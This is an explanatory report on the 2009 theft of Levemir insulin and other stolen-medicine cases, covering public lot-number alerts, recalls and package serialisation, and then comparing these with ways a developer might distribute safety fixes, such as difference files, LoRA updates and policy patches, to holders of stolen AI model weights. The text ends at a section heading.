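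The FDA did not alert the public until June. Associated Press (2010) even gave June as the date of the theft. Novo Nordisk had no legal duty to announce the theft sooner. Pew Charitable Trusts (2011) noted that companies did not have to report thefts even to the FDA.

The first sign that the insulin had reached patients came from a cancer hospital in Houston. On 13 May, Dr John Patlan switched a patient with diabetes to Levemir, which the patient bought at an outside pharmacy. The patient's blood sugar should have fallen but rose uncontrollably. Patlan told a hospital pharmacist, who reported the weak insulin to the FDA and Novo Nordisk on 4 June. About a week later, Kroger told Novo Nordisk that it had found stolen vials on its shelves in Texas, Georgia and Kentucky. The company and the FDA published their alerts on 13 June, 128 days after the theft.

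An earlier alert might have protected people who bought the insulin that spring. The main argument for waiting is that patients may forget a warning before the stolen drugs are sold. Allan Coukell, who directed medical programmes at Pew, told the US Senate that thieves may hide drugs for a year or two until the alarm dies down (*Testimony of Allan Coukell Before the Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation*, 2012). But the FDA could have repeated an early warning, as it repeated the June one in August. The agency later favoured prompt publicity. FiercePharma's *SC company guilty of wholesaling $55 million in stolen drugs* reports that under a procedure the FDA rewrote in 2012, a company whose cargo is stolen should warn the public, and the FDA will do so itself if it finds the company's response inadequate.

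### Why patients could not rely on the insulin's appearance

Insulin is a protein that works only if its molecules keep the right structure. Warmth speeds up the chemical reactions that damage the molecules. Damaged molecules may no longer lower blood sugar properly, but many stay dissolved, and the liquid turns cloudy or shows particles only when enough of them clump together. A vial can therefore lose much of its strength while still looking clear.

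Patients can keep a vial of Levemir at room temperature for several weeks, so a short time out of the refrigerator does not necessarily ruin the insulin. But nobody knew where the stolen vials had been. Tom Kubic, president of the Pharmaceutical Security Institute, an industry body, made this point in Partnership for Safe Medicines' *FDA Warns Public About Stolen Levemir Insulin* (2009). More than four months after the theft, he was certain only that the insulin had not had the care Novo Nordisk would have given it.

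The FDA told patients to look at their insulin before every use and reminded them that Levemir should be clear and colourless. This is good advice for any vial, because cloudiness is a reason to throw Levemir away, but insulin that looks clear may still be weak.

People with diabetes can also measure their blood sugar, a check that most patients taking stolen medicine would not have. But it can reveal the problem only after they have injected the insulin, and blood sugar rises for many other reasons. Patlan's patient was receiving cancer treatment that had already made his diabetes worse, so a less attentive doctor might have blamed the treatment.

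Patients could check the lot number instead of judging a vial's condition or finding out where their pharmacy had bought it. In its June statement, Novo Nordisk said that insulin from the three lots had not gone through its normal distribution channel, so any vial with one of those numbers was suspect.

The alert works only if thieves leave the labels alone. Some thieves replace them completely, according to Tom Gasparoli, an FDA spokesman (Perrone, 2010, *Prescription-drug heists on the rise*). The vial or vials found in Houston still carried one of the original lot numbers, XZF0037. If the thieves had relabelled other vials, a patient who checked the number would have wrongly believed the insulin was safe.

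### The instructions in the alert

The FDA's *Public Health Advisory* gave patients four short instructions, and the agency had separate ones for the trade, which Partnership for Safe Medicines reproduced. Together they covered the following steps:

| Step | Patients | Pharmacies and wholesalers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vial | Look for lot XZF0036, XZF0037 or XZF0038 on the side of the box or vial | Look for the same numbers in stock and on returned vials |
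| Deal with a match | Do not use it; replace it with Levemir from another lot | Do not sell or dispense it; keep the vial |
| Call someone | Novo Nordisk's customer care centre | The FDA's Office of Criminal Investigations |
| Prevent further harm | Speak to a healthcare provider before changing to another brand | Contact patients who received these lots, if records identify them, and ask for the vials back |

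The most important instruction for patients was to replace the affected Levemir. Novo Nordisk noted in the safety information attached to its statement that someone with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An alert that only frightened people away from Levemir could therefore have hurt more of them than the stolen vials did. Patients who switched to Levemir from another lot could keep the same dose. Another brand might require a different dose, so the FDA told patients to get advice before switching brands.

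The instruction to keep the vials was meant to preserve evidence for investigators. Destroying them would have protected patients just as well. The FDA gave pharmacies a telephone number and a website for reporting to its criminal investigators. In its reminder on 26 August, it also asked the public to use the number and website to report any information about the vials, according to Kram (2009).

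### Who the alert was for, and what it asked of them

The FDA addressed the alert to patients, pharmacists and professionals who treat diabetes, according to *Levemir Insulin (Novo Nordisk)* (2009). Nearly all the patients who had stolen vials, and probably most of the pharmacists, did not know the insulin was stolen. This made the FDA's task easier than Microsoft's, because hardly anyone who read the warning had a reason to distrust it. A patient with a stolen vial had broken no rule and could telephone Novo Nordisk without the fear that keeps some users of pirated Windows from installing Microsoft's updates.

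Checking the number took seconds. If it matched, the patient lost part or all of a vial. Each vial was worth at most about $85, based on the value of the whole stolen load divided by the number of Levemir vials, though a pharmacy could have charged more. Replacing one was a real expense for someone without insurance, and the FDA did not say who would pay. Most people would still pay to avoid injecting insulin that might not work.

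A pharmacy had more to lose than a patient did by reporting the stolen insulin, because it might have had a whole shelf of it and would face questions about where it had bought the stock and at what price. Those questions would not worry an honest pharmacist much, but one who had knowingly bought from a dubious wholesaler would have had a reason to throw the vials away quietly or, worse, to keep selling them. Even then, the alert gave patients some protection, because they could check the number on the vial themselves.

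Others also spread the alert. Whiteman Air Force Base's *FDA Issues Public Health Advisory Regarding Levemir Insulin* reprinted the advisory from a county health service. A member of a forum for people with diabetes copied a news agency's report under the heading *If you are taking Levemir you better read this*. Drug Topics' *FDA warns about stolen insulin* relayed the August reminder to pharmacists. There is no count of how many patients saw these notices or checked their vials.

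### Why an ordinary recall could not reach the vials

A recall starts from the manufacturer's sales records. Novo Nordisk had none for the stolen vials because it had never sold them. It knew which truck the vials were on when they left, but not who had bought them from the thieves.

Its letter of 17 February was the closest substitute, but it went to the authorised distribution chain, and the vials were moving outside that chain. Ocean Pharmed and HealthSource were licensed to trade in medicines, but they were probably not on Novo Nordisk's list of authorised distributors. Even if the letter had reached every wholesaler in the country, any that knowingly dealt in stolen drugs would have ignored it.

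The FDA could order a recall of medical devices but not of medicines. Pew Charitable Trusts considered this a significant weakness and wanted Congress to give the agency that power. It would have made little difference in the Levemir case, because Novo Nordisk was willing to act and lacked only the names of the people who had the vials.

Parts of a recall became possible once the insulin reached legitimate pharmacies. Kroger removed the affected lots from its stores. Pharmacies could also contact patients, but the FDA asked them to do so only if they could determine who had received the stolen lots. A pharmacy could know that a patient had bought Levemir without knowing which lot the vial came from. It could still have contacted everyone who had bought Levemir there since February, which would have worried many people with good vials but reached those who never saw the news.

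### The cases against the wholesalers

Investigators had more success working backwards from a vial on Kroger's shelves. They could ask each company who had sold it the insulin, and use search warrants where the paperwork was false. On 21 July 2009, less than six weeks after the public alert, an FDA agent signed the affidavit describing the insulin's route.

Altec pleaded guilty in August 2012 to conspiring to defraud the FDA and to commit other federal offences. It had paid a supplier, William Rodriguez, about $55 million for drugs that it knew came from outside lawful channels, according to the Department of Justice's *South Carolina Pharmaceutical Distribution Company Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme*. Altec also admitted creating false pedigrees. The judge fined it $2 million and ordered it to forfeit another $1 million.

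Rodriguez received a ten-year prison sentence the following month. According to the Department of Justice's *South Florida Man Sentenced to 120 Months in Prison* (2012), he said that many of the drugs came from street-level deals in Miami, where people sold their own medicines, and that others came from cargo thefts.

These convictions may have covered the stolen insulin, but neither announcement mentions Levemir. Rodriguez supplied Altec through companies he controlled in South Carolina, and Ocean Pharmed, which sold Altec the insulin, was also based there. The Department of Justice did not name his companies, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that Ocean Pharmed was one of them. Both cases concerned the resale of drugs, not the theft of the truck.

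### What the recovery figures leave out

When the FDA issued its alert in June, it had one report of a patient harmed by insulin from the stolen lots. By 26 August it had "multiple" reports; CBS News' *FDA: Stay Away from Stolen Insulin* put the number at three. By then the FDA had recovered about 2% of the stolen vials, or roughly 2,600. A Novo Nordisk spokesman gave the same percentage in 2011, and Coukell told the Senate in 2012 that most of the insulin had never been recovered.

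The 2% recovery rate may understate how well the alert worked, because it is a share of all the stolen vials, many of which may never have reached a pharmacy. Investigators traced at least 9,500 vials as far as HealthSource. If those were the only ones that went on to pharmacies, and all the recovered vials were among them, the recovery rate would be about 27%. The true rate was probably lower, because more vials may have been sold through other routes. The FDA did not say how many of the recovered vials came from patients rather than from pharmacies or wholesalers.

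Many patients had probably emptied their stolen vials before the alert, so it came too late for them. Each vial held 10 ml, or 1,000 units of insulin, so a patient who injected 30 units a day would have finished one in about a month. Such a patient who bought a stolen vial in March or April would have had nothing left to return in June.

The figure also leaves out people the alert protected. A patient who found a matching number and threw the vial away was as safe as one who returned it, but the FDA could not count that vial as recovered. It also could not count any vials that thieves or wholesalers destroyed because the published numbers had made them too risky to sell. At least 33,000 vials reached Ocean Pharmed, which leaves up to 96,000 with no publicly known route. The thieves may have dumped them, hidden them or sold them elsewhere.

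The reports of harm are just as hard to interpret. They may have increased from one to three because the alert gave doctors and patients a reason to suspect the insulin, not because the insulin became more dangerous after June. More people were probably harmed than the reports show, since many would have blamed a bad blood sugar reading on diet, illness or a missed dose. Ilisa Bernstein, an FDA official, told Eban that this was the first case in which the agency could directly link stolen medicine to harm in patients. Medicine from earlier thefts may also have harmed people without anyone making the connection.

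We can't judge how well the alert worked without knowing how many stolen vials patients had on 13 June and how many of those they went on to inject, and nobody appears to have collected either number. In its August reminder, the FDA warned that stolen vials might still be on the market.

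## Other stolen and mishandled medicines, and tracing by package

The public heard about the stolen Levemir four months after the theft. Later in 2009, GlaxoSmithKline warned the public about stolen Advair inhalers within about three weeks of the theft, but some of the inhalers still reached pharmacies.

### Advair inhalers from a Virginia warehouse

On 2 August 2009, thieves took 25,600 Advair Diskus inhalers, which treat asthma and chronic lung disease, from a warehouse near Richmond, Virginia. GlaxoSmithKline published the two lot numbers on 24 August and warned people not to dispense, sell or use inhalers from those lots.

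The stolen inhalers were unusually easy to recognise. Both lots had been awaiting distribution, and neither was part of the legitimate supply, according to Secure Pharma Chain's *GSK Advisory* (2009), a blog's copy of the company's notice. A pharmacist who found either lot number on a box could therefore be sure that the inhaler was stolen.

The following summer, inhalers from these lots began turning up in pharmacies. UPI (2010) reported that the FDA issued its own warning on 16 July 2010, almost eleven months after the company's. A company spokesperson told Pharmacy Times that "a small number" had resurfaced. They were the first anyone had found on the market.

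The notice may have deterred some pharmacies from buying the inhalers, but it did not deter all of them. To recognize the stolen inhalers in 2010, a pharmacist would have had to remember two lot numbers from the previous August or keep checking deliveries against a list. The thieves could not have waited much longer to sell them, because the larger of the two lots expired in September 2010.

### Eli Lilly's warehouse in Connecticut

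Amed Villa, who eventually admitted to the Advair theft, took part in a much larger one seven months later. *Citizen of Cuba Sentenced to 7 Years in Prison* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) describes how he and his accomplices climbed onto the roof of an Eli Lilly warehouse in Enfield, Connecticut, on the night of 13 March 2010. They cut a hole, disabled the alarm and loaded more than 40 pallets into a truck. The pallets held thousands of boxes of medicines, including the antidepressant Prozac and the cancer drug Gemzar. Prosecutors valued the goods at about $80 million in 2012, $90 million in 2013 and $60 million in 2016.

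The theft was in the news within days, but a police investigation recovered the drugs. The thieves had driven them to Florida and put them in self-storage units near Miami. On 14 October 2011, 19 months after the theft, investigators searched a storage facility and found medicines from Enfield. Pharmaceutical Commerce reported that investigators recovered all or nearly all of the stolen drugs. Lilly said the recovery had kept the drugs out of pharmaceutical distribution, according to BioSpace's *Feds Arrest Thieves Who Fleeced Eli Lilly and Company Warehouse*.

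As evidence against the thieves, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Charged in $80 Million Pharmaceuticals Theft from Eli Lilly Warehouse* (2012) mentions surveillance video, rental cars, tools bought at a hardware shop and a water bottle that Villa had allegedly touched and left behind. Investigators also found his DNA on items the thieves had discarded. Little of the evidence came from the packages. Lot numbers could confirm where the boxes came from, but they could not help anyone find boxes hidden in a locked storage unit.

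It is less clear why the thieves still had the medicines after 19 months. *Theft of Medicines* (2019), from the Italian medicines agency AIFA, describes specialist thieves who need a "cooling period" before selling a large haul because buyers could trace it. If the Lilly thieves were waiting for the same reason, their fear of being traced protected patients and gave the police time to find the goods.

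Police recovery protects patients but does not save the medicine. AIFA considers recovered medicines waste, because nobody can guarantee that they are still safe.

### Herceptin stolen in Italy

Thieves stole medicines from Italian hospitals up to three times a week in 2012 and 2013. AIFA worked with manufacturers and the police to build a database of stolen medicines. The agency considered six possible destinations for the goods, judged northern Europe the most likely, and sent a blacklist to regulators and companies there.

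AIFA's *Operation Volcano* recounts how, on 31 March 2014, a German distributor checked a delivery of Herceptin, a drug for breast and stomach cancer, from a British wholesaler. The batch (lot) numbers on the vials did not match those on the cartons. Some vials contained liquid, although Herceptin comes as a powder, and some looked as if they had been opened and resealed. The distributor's report reached AIFA the same day, and the agency used the database to match a batch number to a truck theft in Italy.

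The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a public alert 16 days later, though some of the thefts dated back to 2013. EMA's *European Medicines Agency alerts EU healthcare professionals after vials of falsified Herceptin* (2014) listed nine affected batches and described the signs of tampering. At that point no hospital had found an affected vial and nobody had reported harm to a patient. This is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor may blame the cancer when a weakened cancer drug fails. The Council of Europe later noted that nobody had officially measured the harm.

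The criminals exploited parallel trade, in which distributors legally buy medicines in cheaper EU countries and resell them in more expensive ones. They set up bogus wholesalers in countries such as Hungary, Latvia and Cyprus to issue false invoices. Licensed Italian wholesalers bought the stolen medicines and exported them, mostly to Germany. The foreign buyers had to verify only their direct suppliers, the Italian firms, which had real licences.

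The affected batches also contained vials that hospitals had bought legitimately. AIFA therefore proposed recalling only the medicines from suspect sales, not whole batches. Each country's regulator looked for suspect sales whose last buyer was in its own territory. The recall began on 8 August 2014 and covered more than 80 medicines, according to EMA's *Stolen vials of medicine in Italy*.

Recalling vials by sale spared the legitimate ones, but investigators had to work from invoices that criminals had been forging. For some products, AIFA avoided this problem by asking manufacturers which medicines they sold only to Italian hospitals, which may not export or resell them. Any of these medicines in a wholesaler's stock was suspect, even if the paperwork looked valid.

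Hospital thefts stopped in June 2014, and police had arrested more than 60 people by July 2015. But the thieves adapted, and Italy recorded 38 medicine thefts in 2017 and 43 in 2018, including 20 in hospitals each year.

AIFA also surveyed 31 European countries and estimated that together they had more than 150 medicine thefts a year. Their regulators sent one another only 19 rapid alerts about thefts in 2018. AIFA thought such alerts were useful only briefly, because stolen medicines were usually distributed within about two weeks. The Advair and Lilly cases show that some thieves wait much longer.

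### Recent alerts, and a case of bad storage

Regulators still rely on lot numbers. In September 2026 Mexico's health regulator, Cofepris, listed five lots of stolen dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug (El Imparcial's *Cofepris alerta por medicamentos robados y adulterados en CDMX* (2026)). Later that month it issued three more alerts about stolen goods. One was for a stolen lot of Sydolil, a prescription painkiller, that had expired in July, according to Vanguardia's *Cofepris emite tres alertas sanitarias por robo de medicamentos*. The manufacturer had reported the theft, and the regulator feared that people would sell the lot in the street or online.

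India's drug regulator issued a similar alert about Lantus, a long-acting insulin, after thieves stole a consignment on its way to Kolkata. The insulin has to stay between 2°C and 8°C, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stolen Sanofi Lantus insulin batch prompts major DCGI health alert*. The regulator published the batch number, told patients to buy only from authorised sources with a proper invoice, and asked local inspectors to look out for the stock.

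Police sometimes recover stolen medicines so quickly that no alert is needed. Three robbers took about $16,000 worth of weight-loss and diabetes injections from a delivery driver at a pharmacy near Philadelphia. Police found the car and recovered the medicines within minutes, according to CBS News.

Medicines can also spoil without leaving the legitimate trade. In July 2022, the American discount chain Family Dollar recalled over-the-counter products that it had stored outside their labelled temperature limits and mistakenly shipped to some of its shops. The company could use an ordinary recall because it knew where it had sent the products. But a lot number alone could not identify the affected packages, because the damage happened in storage and packages from the same lot in another chain's shops could be fine.

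### When a lot number is not enough

Thieves often take only part of a lot. Cofepris said so in May 2026, when it warned about four stolen medicines (El Informador's *Cofepris emite alerta sanitaria por medicamentos robados* (2026)). Suppose a lot has 10,000 packages and thieves take 500. If everyone with a package from that lot throws it away, they discard 19 good packages for every stolen one. If the regulator tells them to keep using it, some will use stolen medicine.

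Criminals can also put a genuine batch number on the wrong product. *Fake Mounjaro (tirzepatide) KwikPen 15mg pre-filled pens*, a notice from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), described fake weight-loss pens with a batch number that belonged to genuine pens of half the strength, so patients had to check both the number and the dose. These pens were counterfeit, not stolen, but thieves could disguise stolen medicine the same way.

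In December 2025, the FDA (2025) warned about counterfeit Ozempic, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight. The fakes had an authentic lot number, so the agency told patients to check where the letters "EXP/LOT" appeared on the pen. They were above the expiry date and lot number on genuine pens and to the left on the fakes. A careful patient could make this check, but a counterfeiter could easily correct the label next time.

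Another Ozempic alert, in April 2025, was more precise because it also used serial numbers. A serial number identifies a single package, while a lot number may cover thousands. WBHM's *The FDA warns patients about counterfeit Ozempic that may be in circulation* reported that the counterfeits had an authentic lot number but fake serial numbers. The FDA told people to avoid packages from that lot whose serial numbers began with eight particular digits, so everyone else could keep their medicine.

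### How a scan stops a package in Europe

Serial numbers are most useful when a computer checks them. Since 9 February 2019, the EU's rules on falsified medicines have required such checks for most prescription drugs. The manufacturer puts a tamper-evident seal on each package and prints a barcode containing the product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. It also uploads the serial number to a database that pharmacies can query.

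A pharmacist scans the package's barcode before giving the medicine to a patient. If the number is valid and unused, the system marks it as used and the pharmacist can hand over the package. If the number is missing from the database or already marked as used, the system raises an alert and the pharmacist must not supply the medicine.

After a theft, the company responsible for the medicine must deactivate the serial numbers of the stolen packages, if it knows them, and record them as stolen in the database. Under such a system, Novo Nordisk could have blocked the stolen Levemir at every pharmacy that scanned its packages, as soon as it knew which serial numbers were missing. Kroger's pharmacists would not have needed to see the company's letter or remember the lot numbers.

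The system can catch some thefts that nobody reports. Hospitals may scan medicines out of the database when they arrive, well before a patient needs them. If someone then steals a package and sells it to a pharmacy, the pharmacist's scan will show that the number has already been used. This is an advantage over alerts. AIFA found that thieves escape the blacklists by taking small quantities that hospitals do not report.

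Tracing by package also makes copied numbers much less useful. In 2023 the FDA seized thousands of counterfeit Ozempic pens and published a single serial number for identifying them. If counterfeiters put the same number on thousands of packages in Europe, it would work only once, even if it was genuine. But a fake might be scanned first, in which case the patient would receive the fake and the pharmacist who later scanned the genuine package would get the alert.

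Scanning has a more basic weakness for medicines like Herceptin, because the serial number is on the outer carton. Criminals could get a stolen vial past the scan by putting it in a carton with a valid number. The seal is meant to expose this, so someone still has to look at the package.

The system also does not cover all of Europe. Greece and Italy already had their own tracing systems and did not have to join until February 2025. Great Britain stopped applying the rules at the end of 2020, so the Birmingham pharmacy that supplied the fake Mounjaro pens did not have to make this check.

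The number of alerts is a poor measure of how many stolen packages the system catches, because many alerts come from ordinary mistakes, such as a manufacturer failing to upload a number or a pharmacist scanning the same package twice. A useful count would include only alerts that investigators have traced to theft or falsification. Frequent false alarms could also make pharmacists less careful about real ones.

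### How American law treats stolen medicine

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 also requires a serial number on each package of most prescription medicines. When companies sell a medicine to one another, they must pass along electronic records of each package. These records trace the package as far as the pharmacy, but the law does not require pharmacists to scan it when they give it to a patient.

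The law classes stolen medicine as "illegitimate", along with counterfeit and diverted products. If a pharmacy has reason to suspect that a package is illegitimate, it must set the medicine aside and investigate. As part of the investigation, it must check the identifiers on at least three packages or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is greater. If it concludes that the medicine is illegitimate, it has 24 hours to notify the FDA and any trading partners it believes may have received the medicine. Manufacturers and wholesalers have similar duties.

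These rules would have made the Levemir fraud harder. A wholesaler selling the stolen vials would have needed records with serial numbers, and a query to Novo Nordisk could have revealed that the vials were stolen. But a pharmacy that suspected nothing would not have been required to make that query. The European check is stronger here because pharmacists must scan every covered package, including those that look normal.

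The notification duty also starts when a company determines that medicine in its possession or control is illegitimate, so it fits a pharmacy that finds stolen vials on its shelves better than a manufacturer whose truck has just disappeared. The notice goes to the FDA and other companies, so the FDA still has to decide whether to warn patients.

The American system has taken longer to complete than Congress planned. The law set a deadline of November 2023 for electronic tracing of individual packages, but the FDA delayed enforcement for a year and then granted further exemptions. These ran until May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for larger pharmacies. In 2024, the agency gave pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians until 27 November 2026.

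### Medicines sold where nobody scans

A public alert requires patients to check their own medicines, whereas in the European system the pharmacist checks them and patients do not need to know about the theft. The European system is closer to automatic updates than to a patch that users have to download, although the pharmacist must still obey the alert.

How well the system works depends on where thieves sell the medicine. Suppose a manufacturer knows the serial numbers of 90% of the stolen packages, and 60% of the packages go to pharmacies that scan them. If the two shares are independent and pharmacists obey every alert, the system stops 54% of the stolen packages. If thieves respond by selling more elsewhere, and only 20% of the packages go to those pharmacies, it stops 18%. Pharmacy customers are safer in the second case because fewer stolen packages reach pharmacies, but more people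 may buy stolen medicine from other sellers.

AIFA found that some of the medicine stolen from an Italian logistics centre in February 2019 later appeared for sale on the internet and in markets in Egypt, Turkey, India and Ukraine. Demand outside pharmacies is also large in countries with good access to legal medicines. The MHRA seized almost 20 million doses of illegally traded medicines in 2025, though these included many products never authorised for sale in the United Kingdom.

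A pharmacy's scanner doesn't protect people who buy from such sellers. These buyers may also be less inclined to check a lot number if they already know the sale is illegal. In May 2026, Cofepris gave the simpler advice not to buy or use any medicine sold in street markets or other informal shops.

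## What a safety fix for an AI model consists of

A developer can fix a safety problem in an AI model by changing the model's weights or by changing the software and rules around it. Changes to the software and rules take effect on the developer's servers, so they don't affect a stolen copy on someone else's hardware. A change to the weights could help the holder of a stolen copy, but only if the developer releases it as a file that works with that copy.

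### Fixes that stay on the developer's servers

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice when people phrase a question in an unusual way. The quickest fixes leave the model's weights unchanged. A filter can block such questions before they reach the model, or block the answers before they reach the user. The developer can also monitor for accounts that keep asking and ban them, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that its servers add to every conversation. Customers get all these fixes immediately without doing anything.

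The weights file contains none of this, so a stolen copy falls further behind the hosted model whenever the developer improves these protections.

The developer could publish some of these safeguards for holders to set up themselves. New instructions are easy to publish because they are only text, but they may achieve little. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding the instruction "Generate safe responses" to models that produced toxic language helped only marginally. A developer would write something more specific, which might work better. Many filters are themselves models, so the developer could publish those too. The paper used one called LlamaGuard-3 to judge whether answers were safe. But the holder would have to run the filter alongside the stolen model and act on its results.

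Retraining adjusts the model's weights using examples of better answers. The developer then replaces the old file on its servers, and customers may not notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes this as a problem for researchers, because their results can change when a company updates a hosted model. For example, updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 changed their performance on a test of recognising prime numbers by as much as 60%. Researchers who have the weights can avoid this by running a known version for as long as they like.

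Because of the same stability, a fault in a stolen copy remains until somebody replaces or changes the file. Unlike Windows, a weights file cannot fetch updates, because it is only a collection of numbers. The holder can receive updates only if the developer provides them and the holder sets up a way to get them.

### A complete file or a difference file

A developer that doesn't know who has the stolen model could publish the corrected weights in full. This is the simplest fix to install, because the holder only has to replace one file with another, and it works however the holder has changed the old copy. But it also gives everyone the model, so if only one criminal group has the stolen weights, releasing the corrected weights would spread the model far more than the theft did. Publishing the full weights makes sense only if the model is already freely available or the developer no longer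 minds if it is.

The alternative is to publish only the changes. The developer subtracts each original weight from its corrected value and puts the results in a difference file:

difference = corrected weights − original weights

The holder adds the two together:

original weights + difference = corrected weights

Somebody without the original weights has nothing to add the difference to, so they do not get a working model.

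Researchers distributed a model this way in 2023. A group called LMSYS made the chat assistant Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared. Meta gave LLaMA only to people it approved, under a noncommercial licence. Releasing the complete Vicuna weights would have given everyone a working model derived from LLaMA, so LMSYS released the first version as "delta weights" to comply with the licence. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned that the delta could not be used directly. Users had to obtain the original LLaMA weights, convert them to the right format and add the delta. In later instructions, LMSYS said that only the first version required adding a delta.

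When Vicuna appeared at the end of March 2023, copies of LLaMA had been circulating without Meta's permission for weeks. Adding the delta to one of those copies would have produced the same model as adding it to a copy from Meta. LMSYS meant to comply with a licence, not to help people with leaked weights, and Vicuna was a new product, not a safety fix. But its release shows that a difference file can be useful to people the publisher cannot identify, without giving a working model to those who lack the original.

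This method also left much of the work to the user, who had to download the right version of LLaMA and convert it correctly. Otherwise, the user would have added the differences to the wrong numbers.

### How small a difference can be

If retraining changes every weight, the difference file contains as many numbers as the model, so subtraction alone saves no space. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes.

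Developers can make the file much smaller by restricting what retraining may change. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves each matrix alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns and an update of rank 16:

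full matrix: 16,384 × 16,384 = 268,435,456 numbers

update: (16,384 × 16) + (16 × 16,384) = 524,288 numbers

The update has 1/512 as many numbers as the matrix, or about 0.2%. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 1 megabyte, compared with 537 for the matrix. A rank-r update to a square matrix with n rows has 2r/n times as many numbers as the matrix, so for a given rank, this fraction shrinks as the matrix grows.

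A rank-16 update is less flexible than ordinary retraining because it can combine only 16 independent patterns of change in each matrix, while retraining can alter every number separately. A rank-16 update may be enough to make a model refuse a certain kind of request, but a developer would have to test whether it is enough for each fault.

Arif and colleagues went further and put the whole fix outside the weights. They imagined a vendor that wants to correct a model its customers already have without sending them a new one. Their "policy patch" is a short sequence of numbers, learned through training, that the customer's software places in front of every input. It acts somewhat like an instruction, but the numbers need not correspond to any words.

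To make a patch, the researchers first trained it to reproduce the answers of a safer model. They then gave it pairs of answers, one from the safer model and one from the faulty model, and trained it to favour the safer one. The faulty model's weights stayed fixed throughout. They compared the patch with LoRA updates on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights:

| Fix | Numbers added | Share of the model | Reduction in toxicity | Extra running time |
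|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.59% | 73% | 24% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.04% | 69% | 22.5% |
| Policy patch | 0.2 million | 0.003% | 69% | 2.5% |

At two bytes per number, the policy patch would take up about 400 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The rank-16 update was 200 times as large but reduced toxicity by only four percentage points more. File size is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from distributing a fix of this kind.

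Combining fixes was harder. The researchers trained one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias, then averaged them. With the averaged patch, the model produced toxic output as often as it did with no patch. Training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias worked better, but the second round of training weakened the first fix, raising the rate of toxic output from 43% to 58% even with examples of toxicity mixed in. A developer that found a second fault in a stolen model would therefore need to make a new patch covering both faults and ask holders to replace the first.

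### Copies that no longer match the original

A difference file is meant to be applied to the model's original numbers, but people who run models on their own hardware often change those numbers, most commonly by compressing them.

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 different values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, so an original weight of 0.46 is stored as 0.5. The developer's fix lowers the original weight by 0.03, to 0.43, which would round to 0.4 if the developer compressed the corrected model. But a holder who subtracts 0.03 from the compressed weight gets 0.47, which rounds back to 0.5, so the correction is lost.

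A holder can avoid rounding the correction by keeping the update in a separate file and adding its effect while the model runs. The result may still differ from what the developer intended, because the developer trained the update on a slightly different model.

Arif and colleagues tested their approach on compressed (4-bit) versions of three models. The patches reduced the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer to about the level of the safer reference models, which shows that compressed models can be patched. But they seem to have trained each patch for the compressed version, so the test does not show whether a patch made for the original would work as well. A developer could prepare separate patches for the most popular kinds of compression.

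Retraining causes a different problem. If a holder has retrained the model for some purpose of their own, the copy contains the original weights plus the holder's changes. Adding the developer's difference gives:

original weights + holder's changes + difference

The addition is possible as long as the matrices still have the same dimensions. The result may not behave properly, because the developer chose the difference to work only with the original weights.

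Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the difference between the basic and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and added it to the basic version of the older Llama 3.0. The older model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 34.5 to 76.6, the same score Llama 3.0 achieved with its own instruction training. The combined model matched or beat the instruction-trained Llama 3.0 on five of six tests. A difference that a developer makes for one version can therefore sometimes improve another without further training.

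They also found that it can do serious damage. They took five snapshots of OLMo 2, an open model, from different stages of its initial training and trained each one on the same mathematics problems. They then added the resulting differences to the other snapshots. For the last snapshot, the results on a test of school-level mathematics were as follows:

| Difference added to the last snapshot | Correct answers |
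|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From the first snapshot (300,000 steps into the main stage) | 19.6% |
| From the second (600,000 steps) | 17.3% |
| From the third (end of the main stage) | 70.3% |
| From the fourth (midway through the final stage) | 77.1% |
| Its own | 75.5% |

A difference from a nearby snapshot worked as well as the model's own, but one from a distant snapshot made the model much worse than it had been. Someone who installed a badly fitting safety fix might find that the model had lost the abilities they wanted it for, and would probably remove the fix.

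A retrained stolen copy should usually be closer to its original than these distant snapshots were to each other, because it shares all of the original's initial training. That is encouraging for the developer, but Lin and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and safety behaviour may not carry over in the same way.

Several research groups have tried to adapt a difference to a model it does not fit. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, attributed many failures to the way two models can arrange what they have learned differently among their weights. Their method keeps only the parts of a difference that push the new model in a helpful direction. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that existing methods still perform much worse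 than direct retraining, and proposes matching the models' internal signals in two ways at once. If the holder has changed the model's size, for instance by removing parts to make it faster, its matrices may no longer have the same dimensions as those in the difference. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) points out that there is no single right way to transfer a difference between models of different widths.

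These methods would be awkward to use on a stolen copy, because whoever adapts the difference needs access to the receiving model. Rinaldi and colleagues' method, for example, runs a few calculations on that model. The developer does not have the holder's retrained copy, so the holder would have to do this work. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a method that needs no retraining or extra data, but somebody must still have both models.

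### One patch for many retrained copies

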